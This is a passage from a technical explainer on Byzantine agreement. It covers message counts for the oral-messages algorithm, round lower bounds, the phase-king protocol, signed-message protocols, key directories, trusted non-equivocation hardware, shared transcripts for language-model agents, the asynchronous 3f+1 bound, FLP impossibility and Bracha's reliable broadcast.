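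### The number of messages

OM(f) takes f + 1 rounds. In the first, the commander sends n − 1 messages. In the second, each of the n − 1 lieutenants sends a report to the other n − 2. In the third, the recipient of each report passes it on to the n − 3 lieutenants who have not yet handled it, and so on. The total is

(n − 1) + (n − 1)(n − 2) + … + (n − 1)(n − 2)⋯(n − f − 1).

| Generals n | Traitors f | Messages in each round | Total |
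|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 + 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 + 30 + 120 | 156 |
| 10 | 3 | 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 | 3,609 |

The last round accounts for most of the messages. In a group of exactly 3f + 1, its message count is the product of the f + 1 integers from 3f down to 2f, so it is at least (2f)^(f+1). Both the base and the exponent increase with f, so the count grows faster than exponentially. Thirteen generals, four of them traitors, need 108,384 messages in total. If f stays fixed while the group size n grows, the total increases only roughly as n^(f+1).

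In each round, a lieutenant can combine all its reports to the same recipient into one message. For ten generals, this reduces the number of messages from 3,609 to 225, but each message in the last round contains 42 reports. Lamport and colleagues noted this reduction but left open how far a better algorithm could reduce the amount of information sent. They expected any solution to still require many messages.

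### Why f + 1 rounds are necessary

OM(f) sends more messages than necessary, but no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer rounds. Fischer and Lynch (1982) proved in *A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency* that tolerating f faults takes at least f + 1 rounds in the worst case. Dolev and Strong showed that this bound holds whatever kind of information the agents exchange.

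The bound holds even if faulty agents can only crash, not lie. An agent that crashes follows the protocol up to some round, sends only some of its messages in that round, and then sends nothing more. The textbook chapter *Consensus* gives a short proof for this case.

Suppose f = 1 and the agents always decide after one round. If nobody crashes, they decide 0 when all start with 0, and 1 when all start with 1. So if we change the inputs from 0 to 1 one agent at a time, the decision must change at some step. Let P be the agent whose input changes at that step.

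If P crashes before it sends anything, the others cannot know its input, so they make the same decision whether it was 0 or 1. That decision must differ from the decision in one of the two crash-free runs, just before and just after the change to P's input. With the inputs from that run, the group decides one value if P sends all its messages and the other if P sends none. Now suppose P crashes partway through sending, so that its message reaches agent Q but not agent R. Q receives exactly what it would have if P had worked, and R receives exactly what it would have if P had sent nothing. Since both decide at the end of this round, they decide differently.

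A second round would let Q tell R about the message, but a second crash can prevent this. If we start with the run in which P sends all its messages and remove them one recipient at a time, at some point removing a single message changes the decision. At the start of round 2, only that message's recipient knows whether it arrived. The decision therefore depends on what this recipient sends in round 2, and the recipient can also crash partway through sending. Each additional fault can delay a safe decision by one round in the same way, so f faults force the agents to wait until round f + 1. The argument requires n ≥ f + 2, so that at least two agents survive and can disagree.

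An older proof, outlined in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, builds a complete chain of runs from a decision of 0 to a decision of 1. Any two neighbouring runs look the same to at least one working agent, so the decision cannot change from one run to the next.

Protocols in which agents flip coins can avoid this bound. Chor and Coan published one in 1985 that takes on the order of f/log n rounds. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) presents a protocol that takes substantially fewer rounds when f is much smaller than n/log² n.

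### The phase-king algorithm

Dolev and Strong gave the first protocols whose message counts are polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Berman, Garay and Perry published a simpler one, the phase-king algorithm, in 1989. It solves consensus in f + 1 phases of three rounds each, with a different agent serving as king in each phase.

*Phase-King through the lens of Gradecast* (Abraham and Lewis-Pye, 2022) describes each phase as two rounds in which the agents test whether they already agree, followed by a round in which the king settles any disagreement. Agents count their own votes along with those they receive.

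1. Every agent sends its current value to all the others.
2. An agent that has counted at least n − f votes for a value b sends b to everyone. The other agents send nothing. Each agent then counts the messages from this second round. If it has at least n − f copies of b, it adopts b and is *sure*. If it has fewer than that but at least f + 1, it adopts b but remains unsure. Otherwise it keeps its old value and is unsure.
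3. The king sends its current value to everyone. Unsure agents adopt the king's value, and sure agents ignore it.

After the last phase, each agent decides its current value.

The first two rounds ensure that an honest king cannot contradict a sure agent. No two honest agents send different values in round 2. For one to send b and another to send c, the first would need n − f votes for b and the second n − f votes for c. Any two sets of n − f agents share at least n − 2f members, which is at least f + 1 when n ≥ 3f + 1. At least one of these shared voters is honest and would have had to vote for both b and c, which an honest agent never does.

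If an honest agent is sure of b, at least n − f agents sent it b in round 2. At least f + 1 of them are honest, so they sent b to everyone. Only faulty agents, of which there are at most f, sent other values, so every honest agent adopts b. An honest king therefore sends b, which the unsure agents accept and the sure agents already hold. If no honest agent is sure, they all take the king's value. In both cases, all honest agents hold the same value at the end of a phase with an honest king.

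There are f + 1 kings and at most f faulty agents, so at least one king is honest, though the agents do not need to know which one. Once the honest agents agree, each of them receives at least n − f matching votes in every later phase, so it is sure and ignores the king. A later faulty king therefore cannot undo the agreement. This also gives validity, because honest agents that all start with the same value are sure from the first phase.

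The four agents from the earlier example, where a single vote failed, can now reach agreement. A and B favour attack, C favours retreat, and D is Byzantine. With n = 4 and f = 1, an agent needs three matching messages to be sure and two to adopt a value in round 2. Suppose D is king in phase 1 and A in phase 2.

| Honest agent | Starting value | After phase 1 (king D) | After phase 2 (king A) |
|---|---|---|---|
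| A | attack | retreat | retreat |
| B | attack | attack | retreat |
| C | retreat | attack | retreat |

In phase 1, D again votes "attack" to A and "retreat" to B and C. A counts three votes for attack and sends "attack" in round 2, while B and C see a tie and send nothing. Only A and D can send anything in that round, so nobody gets the three matching messages needed to be sure. As king, D then tells A to retreat and B and C to attack.

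In phase 2, suppose D votes "retreat" to everyone. All three honest agents see a tie, so they are unsure, and B and C adopt the value sent by A, the king, which is "retreat". D could instead vote "attack" to B and C and support "attack" again in round 2, which would make them sure of it. But A would then receive "attack" from both B and C in round 2, adopt it and send it out as king. D can influence which value the honest agents choose, but it can't stop them from agreeing.

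Each phase requires at most 2n(n − 1) messages for the two voting rounds and n − 1 for the king. The table compares the phase-king message counts with those for reaching consensus by running n oral-message broadcasts at once, one from each agent. The phase-king counts are upper limits because honest agents may send no messages in the second voting round.

| n | f | OM(f), n broadcasts: rounds | Messages | Phase-king: rounds | Messages |
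|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 36 | 6 | 54 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 1,092 | 9 | 270 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 36,090 | 12 | 756 |
| 13 | 4 | 5 | 1,408,992 | 15 | 1,620 |

The messages can also be short, and *Consensus* shows that one bit per message is enough when the only values are 0 and 1. For longer values, the agents can first spend two rounds narrowing the choice to one candidate and a fixed default. In the first round, each agent announces its input and keeps it as its candidate if at least n − f agents announced the same one. Otherwise, its candidate is the default. In the second round, the agents announce their candidates. An agent that sees at least n − f copies of a candidate other than the default starts the phase-king algorithm with input 1, and the others start with 0. If the result is 1, every honest agent already knows the candidate and adopts it. If the result is 0, they all use the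 default.

Berman and Garay's *Asymptotically optimal distributed consensus* gives a faster protocol, which uses only 2f + 2 rounds and one-bit messages but requires more than 4f agents.

When f grows in proportion to n, the phase-king algorithm sends on the order of n³ messages. Decentralized Thoughts (2024) explains how to reduce this to n² by replacing the f + 1 kings with two committees, each containing half of the agents. Each committee in turn runs consensus among its members, who send the result to all agents. An unsure agent adopts the value that most members of the committee report. If fewer than a third of all agents are faulty, then fewer than a third are faulty in at least one committee, and that committee serves as an honest king. The committees reach consensus by the same method, splitting into halves until the groups are small. *Partial Synchrony for Free* (2024) recounts Dolev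 and Reischuk's proof that any deterministic protocol must exchange at least on the order of n² bits, so n² is the best possible order of growth for such protocols.

The phase-king algorithm still takes three times the minimum of f + 1 rounds. *Fully Polynomial Byzantine Agreement for n > 3t Processors in t + 1 Rounds* (Garay and Moses, 1998) solved the open problem of reaching that minimum with only 3f + 1 agents and polynomial communication and computation.

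## What signed messages change

If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature (assumption A4), a lieutenant can check the commander's signature on an order instead of relying on another lieutenant's account of it. Lamport and colleagues showed that a commander can then broadcast an order despite any number of traitors, so three generals can tolerate one traitor.

### The signed-message algorithm

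In the algorithm SM(m), the commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant. The lieutenants add their own signatures and pass it on, for up to m rounds. A group runs SM(f) to tolerate f traitors.

Each lieutenant i keeps a set V(i) of the different orders he has seen with the commander's signature. A function called *choice* turns this set into one order. It must return v if v is the only order in the set, and "retreat" if the set is empty. Otherwise it may return any order, as long as every lieutenant uses the same function.

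```
SM(m):
    each lieutenant i starts with an empty set V(i)
    the commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant
    when lieutenant i receives an order v with valid signatures
            from the commander and k lieutenants,
            and v is not yet in V(i):
        i adds v to V(i)
        if k < m, i adds his signature and sends the message
            to every lieutenant who has not signed it
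    when no more messages can arrive:
        i obeys choice(V(i))
```

Suppose there are three generals, the commander is the traitor, and *choice* returns "retreat" whenever the set contains more than one order. The commander signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2.

| Lieutenant | Signed orders after round 1 | Signed orders after round 2 | Obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | attack, retreat | retreat |
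| 2 | retreat | attack, retreat | retreat |

Both lieutenants end up with two contradictory orders signed by the commander. Only he could have signed them, so the lieutenants know he is a traitor. They make the same choice because they have the same set of orders.

If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, a traitorous Lieutenant 2 can forward the order or stay silent, but he cannot show Lieutenant 1 a signed order to retreat. The only signed order Lieutenant 1 has is to attack, so he attacks. Without signatures, Lieutenant 2 could claim that the commander ordered a retreat, and Lieutenant 1 could not tell which of them was the traitor.

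### The chain of signatures

A loyal commander sends the same order directly to every lieutenant, and nobody can forge a different one. Each loyal lieutenant's set therefore contains only that order, which satisfies IC2.

If the commander is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants must end up with identical sets. Suppose loyal Lieutenant i adds an order v to his set, and consider another loyal lieutenant, j. If j's signature is on the message, j already has v. If not, there are two possibilities:

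- **The message carries fewer than f lieutenants' signatures.** Lieutenant i still has a round in which to relay it, so he signs it and sends it to j.
- **The message carries f lieutenants' signatures.** The commander is one of the f traitors, so at most f − 1 lieutenants are traitors and at least one of the signers is loyal. That signer sent v to the other lieutenants when he first received it, so j has v too.

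This argument never compares the number of loyal generals with the number of traitors, so the algorithm has no minimum group size. (With fewer than f + 2 generals, there may be only one loyal general left, and the conditions hold trivially.)

The number of signatures also protects against orders that a traitor reveals late. Suppose two of four generals, the commander and Lieutenant 3, are traitors. The commander sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and secretly gives Lieutenant 3 a signed "retreat". If the algorithm stopped after two rounds, Lieutenant 3 could show the retreat order to Lieutenant 1 alone in round 2. Lieutenant 1 would then have two orders and Lieutenant 2 only one. SM(2) has a third round, in which Lieutenant 1 forwards the retreat order to Lieutenant 2.

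Lieutenant 3 might instead wait until round 3. But an order that arrives in round 3 needs three signatures, and the traitors can supply only two, so Lieutenant 1 rejects it. Lamport and colleagues enforce this rule with time-outs. A lieutenant waits longer for messages with more signatures and ignores any that arrive after their time limit.

Signatures also help when some generals have no direct link. Without signatures, a network must stay connected after the removal of any 2f agents. With signatures, the loyal generals need only be connected to one another for Lamport and colleagues' algorithm SM(n − 2) to work with any number of traitors. A ring of generals can tolerate one traitor with signatures but none without them. A broken link that does not forge signed messages has the same effect as a missing link, so it no longer counts as a traitor.

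### Dolev and Strong's version

Lamport and colleagues gave the same upper limit on the number of messages for SM(f) as for OM(f), and this limit grows exponentially with f. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, Dolev and Strong (1982) reduced the number of messages by having each agent relay only the first two values it accepts. An agent accepts a value in round k only if k different agents have signed it. If an agent has accepted no value or more than one, it uses a default.

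Two values are enough because together they prove that the sender is faulty. Any honest agent that receives both will use the default, and further values would not change that.

The sender transmits n − 1 messages, and each of the other n − 1 agents relays at most two values to n − 2 others, for a total of at most (n − 1) + 2(n − 1)(n − 2) messages. For ten agents the limit is 153, even if eight of them may be faulty, compared with 3,609 for OM(3). The messages become longer, though, because each can carry up to f + 1 signatures. Decentralized Thoughts' *Dolev-Strong* (2019) gives the total data as on the order of n²f words.

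The protocol takes f + 1 rounds, the minimum for any deterministic protocol, with or without signatures. Dolev and Strong also described a version that needs fewer messages, on the order of nf. In this version, f + 1 agents serve as relays, and all others send messages only to them. At least one relay is honest, so every value still reaches everyone, but relaying adds one round. In their 1983 journal article, they achieved the same order of growth without the extra round.

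### Where the ring proof fails

Signatures invalidate the simulation step of the ring proof. To deceive B and C, the faulty agent A simulates the programs A′, B′, C′ and A in a chain. The real C exchanges messages with the simulated A′, which receives messages from the simulated B′. In a signed protocol, A′ may have to show C a message from B′ with B's signature on it. But B′ started with 1, while the real B started with 0 and never signed that message. A has B's program but not B's secret signing key, so it cannot produce the signature.

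C therefore does not receive the same messages as in the ring and need not make the same decision. A can still simulate anything it would sign itself, including contradictory statements to B and C, but these only give B and C proof that A is faulty.

### Consensus still needs an honest majority

The result for any number of traitors applies to broadcast but not to consensus. For synchronous networks with signatures, *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017) gives the limits as f < n for broadcast and f < n/2 for consensus.

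The second limit follows from the earlier argument about two halves with opposite inputs. If half of the agents may be faulty, the faulty half can claim the wrong input and then follow the protocol, and the other half cannot tell this from honest disagreement. These faulty agents sign only their own messages and never equivocate, so neither signatures nor a mechanism that prevents equivocation can reduce the requirement below 2f + 1.

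Consensus is possible with 2f + 1 agents. Each agent broadcasts its input with Dolev and Strong's protocol, and all take the majority of the resulting list, as *Synchrony/Asynchrony vs. Stationary/Mobile?* (2023) describes. With only 2f agents, they would still all obtain the same list, but if it contained "attack" twice and "retreat" twice, they could not tell which pair came from the honest agents.

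The smallest groups in which each task is possible and not trivial are therefore:

| Faults tolerated | Broadcast or consensus without signatures | Consensus with signatures | Broadcast with signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The literature sometimes appears to contradict this. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, includes a table of minimum group sizes for consensus that has no 2f + 1 requirement for synchronous networks with signatures. But Dwork and colleagues note that the algorithm for this case requires a distinguished sender to have signed the initial values. A faulty agent then cannot claim an input that the sender never signed, so the argument about the two halves no longer applies.

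Consensus with 2f + 1 agents need not take f + 1 rounds if the agents can make random choices. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* presents a protocol that takes 10 rounds on average, however large f is, if the faulty agents are fixed in advance. The average is 16 rounds against an adversary that chooses which agents to corrupt during the run and sees honest agents' messages before sending its own.

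### Keys and sequence numbers

An agent signs a message with a private key that it keeps secret, and everyone else checks the digital signature with the matching public key. The proofs above assume that nobody can forge a signature or obtain an honest agent's private key.

The faults that designers expect determine how hard signatures must be to forge. For random hardware failures, Lamport and colleagues proposed multiplying the message, encoded as a number, by a secret odd number K and keeping the remainder after division by a power of two. With K = 3 and a divisor of 16, the signature on message 5 is 15. Another processor checks the signature by multiplying it by 11, the inverse of 3, to get 165, then dividing by 16, which leaves a remainder of 5, the original message. A real system would use much larger numbers, so that a malfunctioning processor would almost never produce a valid signature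 by accident. But anyone who knows the checking number can easily calculate K, so stopping a deliberate attacker requires cryptography.

An attacker who steals an honest agent's private key can sign contradictory messages in its name. In the usual analysis, that agent counts as one of the f faulty ones, even if it follows the protocol. Gupta, Gopal and colleagues (2012), in *A New Look at Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Generals*, argue that such an agent should not count as faulty and that a protocol must protect it too.

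Signed messages also need sequence numbers, because a signature remains valid after the decision it was meant for. Suppose a loyal commander signed "attack" yesterday and signs "retreat" today. A traitor who kept yesterday's order could show it to the other lieutenants, who would then have two signed orders and wrongly conclude that the commander is a traitor. Lamport and colleagues therefore attach a sequence number to each value, so that the commander never signs the same message twice.

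The same problem arises when a group runs several protocols at once. If the agents can't tell the runs apart, two parallel runs are enough to make signed agreement insecure when more than a third of the agents are faulty. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* (Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin, 2004) showed that agents can safely run many protocols at once, with any number of faulty agents, if each run has a unique identifier that every agent knows.

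Even a perfect signature proves only who signed a message, not that its content is true.

### Agreement on the key directory

The agents must also agree in advance on which public key belongs to whom. Borcherding, in *Levels of Authentication in Distributed Agreement*, examined what happens when this agreement is incomplete. He considered broadcast in a synchronous network and found that the minimum group size depends on what the honest agents know about one another's keys:

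| State of the key directory | Smallest group for broadcast with f faults |
|---|---|
| No keys | 3f + 1 |
| Each agent hands out its own key, and faulty agents may give different keys to different agents | 3f + 1 |
| Honest agents never hold different keys for the same agent, but some may lack a faulty agent's key | 2f + 1 |
| All honest agents hold the same keys for everyone | no minimum |

If each agent hands out its own public key, the others can challenge it to prove that it has the matching private key. This prevents a faulty agent from claiming an honest agent's public key. But a faulty agent can still give different keys of its own to different agents, and in that case signatures do not reduce the minimum of 3f+1 agents.

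Suppose A is the sender in a group of three. A gives B and C different public keys, then sends them different values, each signed with the matching private key. When B forwards its value to C, C cannot verify the signature with the key it has. C cannot tell whether A is faulty and gave out two keys, or A is honest and B made up the signature, which is the same dilemma that two lieutenants face without signatures. If A is honest, C must keep the value it received from A, so it has to do so in both cases. B is in the same position and keeps the other value.

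Some agents may be unable to sign. Borcherding showed that if the sender is one of them, the group needs at least 2f + 1 agents with known keys to do better than the unsigned bound of 3f + 1 agents.

Agreeing on a directory of public keys is itself an agreement problem. A group with at least 3f + 1 members can solve it by broadcasting each agent's key with an unsigned protocol at the start. After that, signed broadcasts work no matter how many agents become faulty. A smaller group needs outside help, such as a trusted person who carries the keys between sites.

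### Hardware that prevents equivocation

Signatures let agents prove equivocation after it happens. Another approach prevents equivocation by giving each agent a small trusted device that the agent cannot tamper with. *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues) describes two such designs. A2M ("attested append-only memory") keeps a log; an agent can add entries but cannot change existing ones. TrInc reduces the device to a key and a counter that never decreases. The replication protocol MinBFT also uses a trusted counter.

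When an agent sends a message, the device certifies it together with the next counter number. It never certifies two messages with the same number. If a faulty agent sends "attack" with number 7 to one agent, it cannot send "retreat" with number 7 to another. It could use number 8 for the second message, but receivers can guard against this by processing the numbers in order and waiting for any that are missing.

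In 2012 Clement and colleagues proved that preventing equivocation is not enough to lower the 3f + 1 bound in an asynchronous network. The system that A2M's designers had built with it suggested otherwise, because it needed only 2f + 1 replicas. The proof concerns *reliable broadcast*, which is easier than consensus because the honest agents need not output anything if the sender is faulty. Even reliable broadcast requires 3f + 1 agents if they have trusted devices but no *transferable authentication*, meaning proof of origin that a receiver can pass on.

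Suppose A broadcasts a value to B and C, and messages between A and C are very slow. A and B must be able to output A's value without hearing from C, because C may have crashed. If A then crashes, C must output the same value based only on B's report. A faulty B can therefore send C the messages it would have sent if A had broadcast a different value. C outputs that value, while A outputs its own. B's device does not stop this, because B has not sent contradictory messages to different agents. If A had signed its value, C could have rejected B's false report.

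Clement and colleagues proved that signatures alone do not lower the asynchronous bound either, but that the two tools together do. With both, designers can convert a protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine faults. The converted protocol uses the same number of agents and messages, but the messages are longer. Crash-tolerant consensus protocols can work with 2f + 1 agents, so the converted protocols can too.

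Any agent must be able to check the signatures. Many systems use faster *message authentication codes*, which rely on a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. *uBFT* (2022) points out that even a set of these codes, one for each receiver, does not provide transferable authentication.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the Tendermint blockchain protocol, notes that a faulty agent with such a device cannot equivocate but is still Byzantine. It can tell every agent the same lie, or send a message to some agents and not others. According to *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (2021), an asynchronous group with both tools can tolerate any faulty minority for a weak form of agreement, but not for one in which only honest agents' inputs count as valid. All these results require the trusted part of each agent to fail only by crashing.

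### A shared transcript

A broadcast channel that delivers the same message to every agent also prevents equivocation. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, attribute the 3f + 1 requirement to equivocation and note that 2f + 1 agents are enough with such a channel.

Language-model agents have a channel of this kind if they all write to one shared transcript and a trusted host shows each of them the same text. In a synchronous setting they can then reach consensus in one round:

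1. Each agent posts its vote before a deadline.
2. The host closes the round and shows every agent the same list of votes with their authors.
3. Each agent counts one vote per author, replaces missing votes with a fixed default, and takes the majority. If there is no majority, it uses the default.

All honest agents count the same list, so they agree. If they all start with v, at least f + 1 of the 2f + 1 votes are for v, so they decide v. In the earlier example with four agents, D told A to attack and B and C to retreat. On a shared transcript, D can post only one vote. If it posts "attack", all three honest agents attack, and if it posts "retreat", they all see a tie and retreat.

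One round is enough because a post reaches either everyone or no one. The proof that agents need f + 1 rounds depends on a faulty agent that sends its message to only some of the others. The 2f + 1 minimum still applies because the faulty agents in its proof never send conflicting messages to different agents.

The host must identify each author correctly, include every post that arrives on time, leave the text unchanged and close the round at the same point for everyone. If it shortens or summarises the transcript differently for different agents, even unintentionally, they no longer have a common channel. A faulty host can make the agents disagree by showing each one a different set of votes, even if none of the agents is faulty. The group's ability to tolerate f faulty agents therefore depends on the host working correctly.

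Signatures reduce this dependence on the host without removing it. If the agents sign their posts and share a key directory, the host cannot alter an honest agent's vote or invent one. It can still show a vote to some agents and hide it from others. The agents could compare their copies of the transcript over direct links, but if the copies differ, the agents still have to agree on which votes to count. Several machines could keep the transcript instead of one, but they would need their own Byzantine agreement protocol to keep their copies identical.

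## Why 3f+1 returns when message delays have no known limit

In a synchronous network, agents that sign their messages can reach consensus with 2f + 1 members, because an agent that waits long enough will hear from every honest agent. When delays have no known limit, no wait guarantees this, so the minimum returns to 3f + 1, with or without signatures.

### Waiting for n − f replies

Suppose an agent collects votes from all n agents, including itself. Up to f faulty agents may never vote, so the agent has to act once it has n − f votes, or it could wait forever. Bracha and Toueg, in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols* (1985), use this rule in each round of their protocols. But the missing votes may belong to honest agents whose messages are slow, in which case all f faulty agents may be among those that answered.

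Setting a time limit and treating late agents as faulty does not help. If the limit is too short, the agents may soon treat every agent as faulty, and the protocol's guarantees, which cover only non-faulty agents, then apply to none of them. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, rejects time limits for this reason. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999), by Castro and Liskov, criticises two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, that removed apparently faulty machines from the group. This was a security risk because an attacker could defeat such a system by slowing down honest machines until the others excluded them, which is generally easier than taking control of one.

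A set of n − f agents must therefore be enough to act on, which makes it a quorum. Suppose one honest agent decides "attack" because a quorum voted for it, and another decides "retreat" because a different quorum voted for that. The two quorums have 2(n − f) members in total, but there are only n agents, so they share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members. An honest agent votes only once, so a single honest agent in the overlap rules out the conflict. Since all f faulty agents may be in the overlap, it must have more than f members:

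n − 2f > f, which means n ≥ 3f + 1.

With four agents and one fault, a quorum has three members. Any two quorums share at least two agents, so at least one shared agent is honest. With three agents, a quorum has two members, and two quorums may share only one agent, which may be the faulty one. Suppose A favours attack, C favours retreat, and the faulty agent B signs "attack" for A and "retreat" for C. A and C each hold two of three signed votes for their own choice, and neither can safely wait for the third vote. In a synchronous network, A would wait for C's report, which would contain B's signed "retreat" and expose B.

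If faulty agents can only crash, they never vote for two values, so one shared member is enough, whether faulty or not. The condition is then n − 2f ≥ 1, or n ≥ 2f + 1.

### Two groups that cannot hear each other in time

The counting argument shows that quorum votes fail with 3f agents, but some other kind of protocol might still work. Dwork and colleagues excluded this possibility with a proof that covers every deterministic protocol. Assume that a protocol guarantees consensus for 3f agents in a partially synchronous network, and divide the agents into three groups of f, called P, Q and R. Consider three runs:

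| Run | Group P | Group Q | Group R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest, input 0 | honest, input 0 | silent from the start | P and Q decide 0 |
| 2 | silent from the start | honest, input 1 | honest, input 1 | Q and R decide 1 |
| 3 | honest, input 0 | faulty | honest, input 1 | P decides 0, R decides 1 |

In run 1, the protocol has to tolerate f silent agents, so P and Q decide by some time T₁. Validity requires them to decide 0. Even a weak form of validity that applies only when no agent is faulty requires this, because R might be honest and also start with 0 but have slow messages, and P and Q could not tell that case from run 1 before T₁. By the same reasoning, Q and R decide 1 by some time T₂ in run 2.

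In run 3, the network delays all messages between P and R until both T₁ and T₂ have passed. Q behaves towards P as it did in run 1, with input 0, and towards R as it did in run 2, with input 1. P receives the same messages as in run 1 and decides 0. R receives the same messages as in run 2 and decides 1. P and R are both honest but have made opposite decisions, so the assumed protocol cannot exist. The argument works whenever P, Q and R have at most f members each.

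The delay in run 3 is finite, so it fits both definitions of partial synchrony. The limit on delays may be larger than T₁ and T₂, or it may start to hold only after those times.

Signatures make no difference, because Q signs both conflicting sets of messages with its own keys. In the ring proof for synchronous networks, a faulty agent had to show one neighbour messages that the other neighbour never signed. Here Q never has to quote R to P, because R sends nothing in run 1, and Q can quote P's messages because P did sign them. P and R end up with contradictory signed statements from Q, but they can compare them only after deciding. The argument does not apply if trusted devices prevent Q from equivocating.

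The 3f + 1 bound depends on uncertainty about message delays, not about how fast agents run. Dwork and colleagues also considered a network that always delivers messages within a known time, while agents run at uncertain speeds. With signatures, 2f + 1 agents are then enough, although their protocol again achieves full validity only if a distinguished sender has signed the inputs.

### The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem

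With 3f + 1 agents, consensus is possible in a partially synchronous network, but no number of agents is enough for a deterministic protocol in a fully asynchronous one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), proved that no such protocol can guarantee a decision if even one agent may crash without warning. They assumed that the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and that no agent lies. They required only that some agent eventually decide, that no two agents decide differently, and that both 0 and 1 be possible outcomes.

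The group is *undecided* if it could still reach either value, depending on the order in which messages arrive. At least one set of inputs leaves it undecided at the start. If every set of inputs fixed the outcome in advance, there would be a case where the outcome depended on a single agent's input, as in the proof that f + 1 rounds are necessary, and that agent might crash before it sends anything.

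From any undecided state, the network can also deliver any given waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the group undecided. If this failed for some message m to agent p, there would be a state where delivering m immediately fixes the outcome as 0, while delivering another message m′ first and then m fixes it as 1. If m′ goes to a different agent, the order of the two deliveries doesn't matter, so the outcomes cannot differ. If m′ also goes to p, p might stop at this point, and the others would have to decide without it. Their decision would have to agree with both outcomes, which is impossible.

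The network can repeat this step forever, so no agent ever decides, even though every agent keeps working and the network eventually delivers every message. No agent crashes in this run, but the agents have to allow for the possibility that one might. The timing of a crash also matters. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson gave a protocol that works if a majority of the agents are alive at the start and none of them dies during the run, even though nobody knows in advance which agents are dead.

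They suggested two ways around the theorem. One is to make more realistic assumptions about timing. The other is to require only that the protocol terminate with probability 1, which means that a run without a decision is possible but has probability zero.

### Randomised consensus

Bracha and Toueg took the probabilistic approach and proved that asynchronous consensus with Byzantine faults is possible if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1. Their proof that 3f agents are too few is a rigorous version of the quorum argument. It takes two sets, each containing about two-thirds of the agents. The sets overlap in at most a third of the agents, so all the agents in the overlap may be faulty. After one set decides 0, the agents in the overlap act as if this had never happened and help the other set decide 1. These faulty agents sign only their own messages, so the argument also holds with signatures.

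In Bracha and Toueg's protocol for 3f + 1 agents, the randomness comes from the network. Bracha and Toueg assume that each round has at least a fixed chance that all agents hear from the same n − f honest agents. In each phase, every agent announces its value, waits until it has accepted n − f announcements, and adopts the majority value. It decides on a value once more than (n + f)/2 of the accepted announcements contain it. By their estimate, a large group in which no agent fails needs at most 3.6 phases on average. If the number of Byzantine agents grows in proportion to n, however, their upper limit on the average time grows exponentially.

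A network that an attacker controls might not be random in this way. Bracha's *Asynchronous byzantine agreement protocols* (1987) considers a message system that helps the faulty agents prevent a decision. The agents then have to flip coins themselves, but they still reach agreement with probability 1.

### Consensus when messages eventually arrive on time

Dwork and colleagues relied on partial synchrony instead. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, had extended the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson result by examining which synchrony conditions make consensus possible. A known limit on either message delays or the agents' relative speeds is not enough if the other has no limit.

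In the signed protocol by Dwork and colleagues, the agents take turns as leader. In each turn, every agent sends the leader a signed list of the values it finds acceptable. If at least n − f agents accept some value v, the leader proposes v and attaches their signed lists as proof. An agent that receives a valid proposal *locks* v and sends an acknowledgement. The leader decides v when it has 2f + 1 acknowledgements.

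While an agent has a lock on v, it accepts no other value. It releases the lock only if it sees proof of a valid lock on another value from the same turn or a later one. Once an honest leader has decided v, at least f + 1 honest agents have locked it. Any other value would need acceptance from n − f agents, but at most n − f − 1 can still accept one, so no later leader can obtain a valid proof for a different value, however long the network delays messages.

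Each agent decides only in its own turn as leader, so the group needs a full cycle of turns for everyone to decide. Once the delays settle and the agents have shown one another their locks, every honest leader can decide in its turn. A turn takes four rounds, and all honest agents decide within 4(n + 1) rounds after the delays settle, or 20 rounds for four agents. Dwork and colleagues also gave a version without signatures, in which agents repeat what they have heard so that others can confirm it by counting. This version also needs 3f + 1 agents and takes up to 6(n + 1) rounds. In a partially synchronous network, signatures can therefore make a protocol faster, but they do not reduce the number of agents needed.

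### Bracha's reliable broadcast

When message delays have no known limit, agents cannot distinguish a silent sender from an honest one whose messages are slow. Broadcast requires them to eventually output a value without hearing from a silent sender, but also to output an honest sender's value however late it arrives. No number of agents makes it possible to meet both requirements. Bracha and Toueg therefore gave up guaranteed termination when the sender is faulty. In *reliable broadcast*, all honest agents output an honest sender's value, and if the sender is faulty, either they all output the same value or none of them outputs anything.

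The standard protocol for this task is due to Bracha, who first presented it in 1984, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *Living with Asynchrony* (2020). It uses only authenticated channels. Bracha and Toueg's version has three types of message:

1. **Send.** The sender sends its value v to every agent.
2. **Echo.** An agent that receives v from the sender sends "echo v" to everyone. It also does so if it has received more than (n + f)/2 echoes of v, or f + 1 "ready v" messages.
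3. **Ready.** An agent that has more than (n + f)/2 echoes of v, or f + 1 "ready v" messages, sends "ready v" to everyone.
4. **Output.** An agent that has 2f + 1 "ready v" messages outputs v.

Each honest agent sends only one echo and one ready message, and agents count their own messages toward the thresholds. With n = 3f + 1, the echo threshold is 2f + 1.

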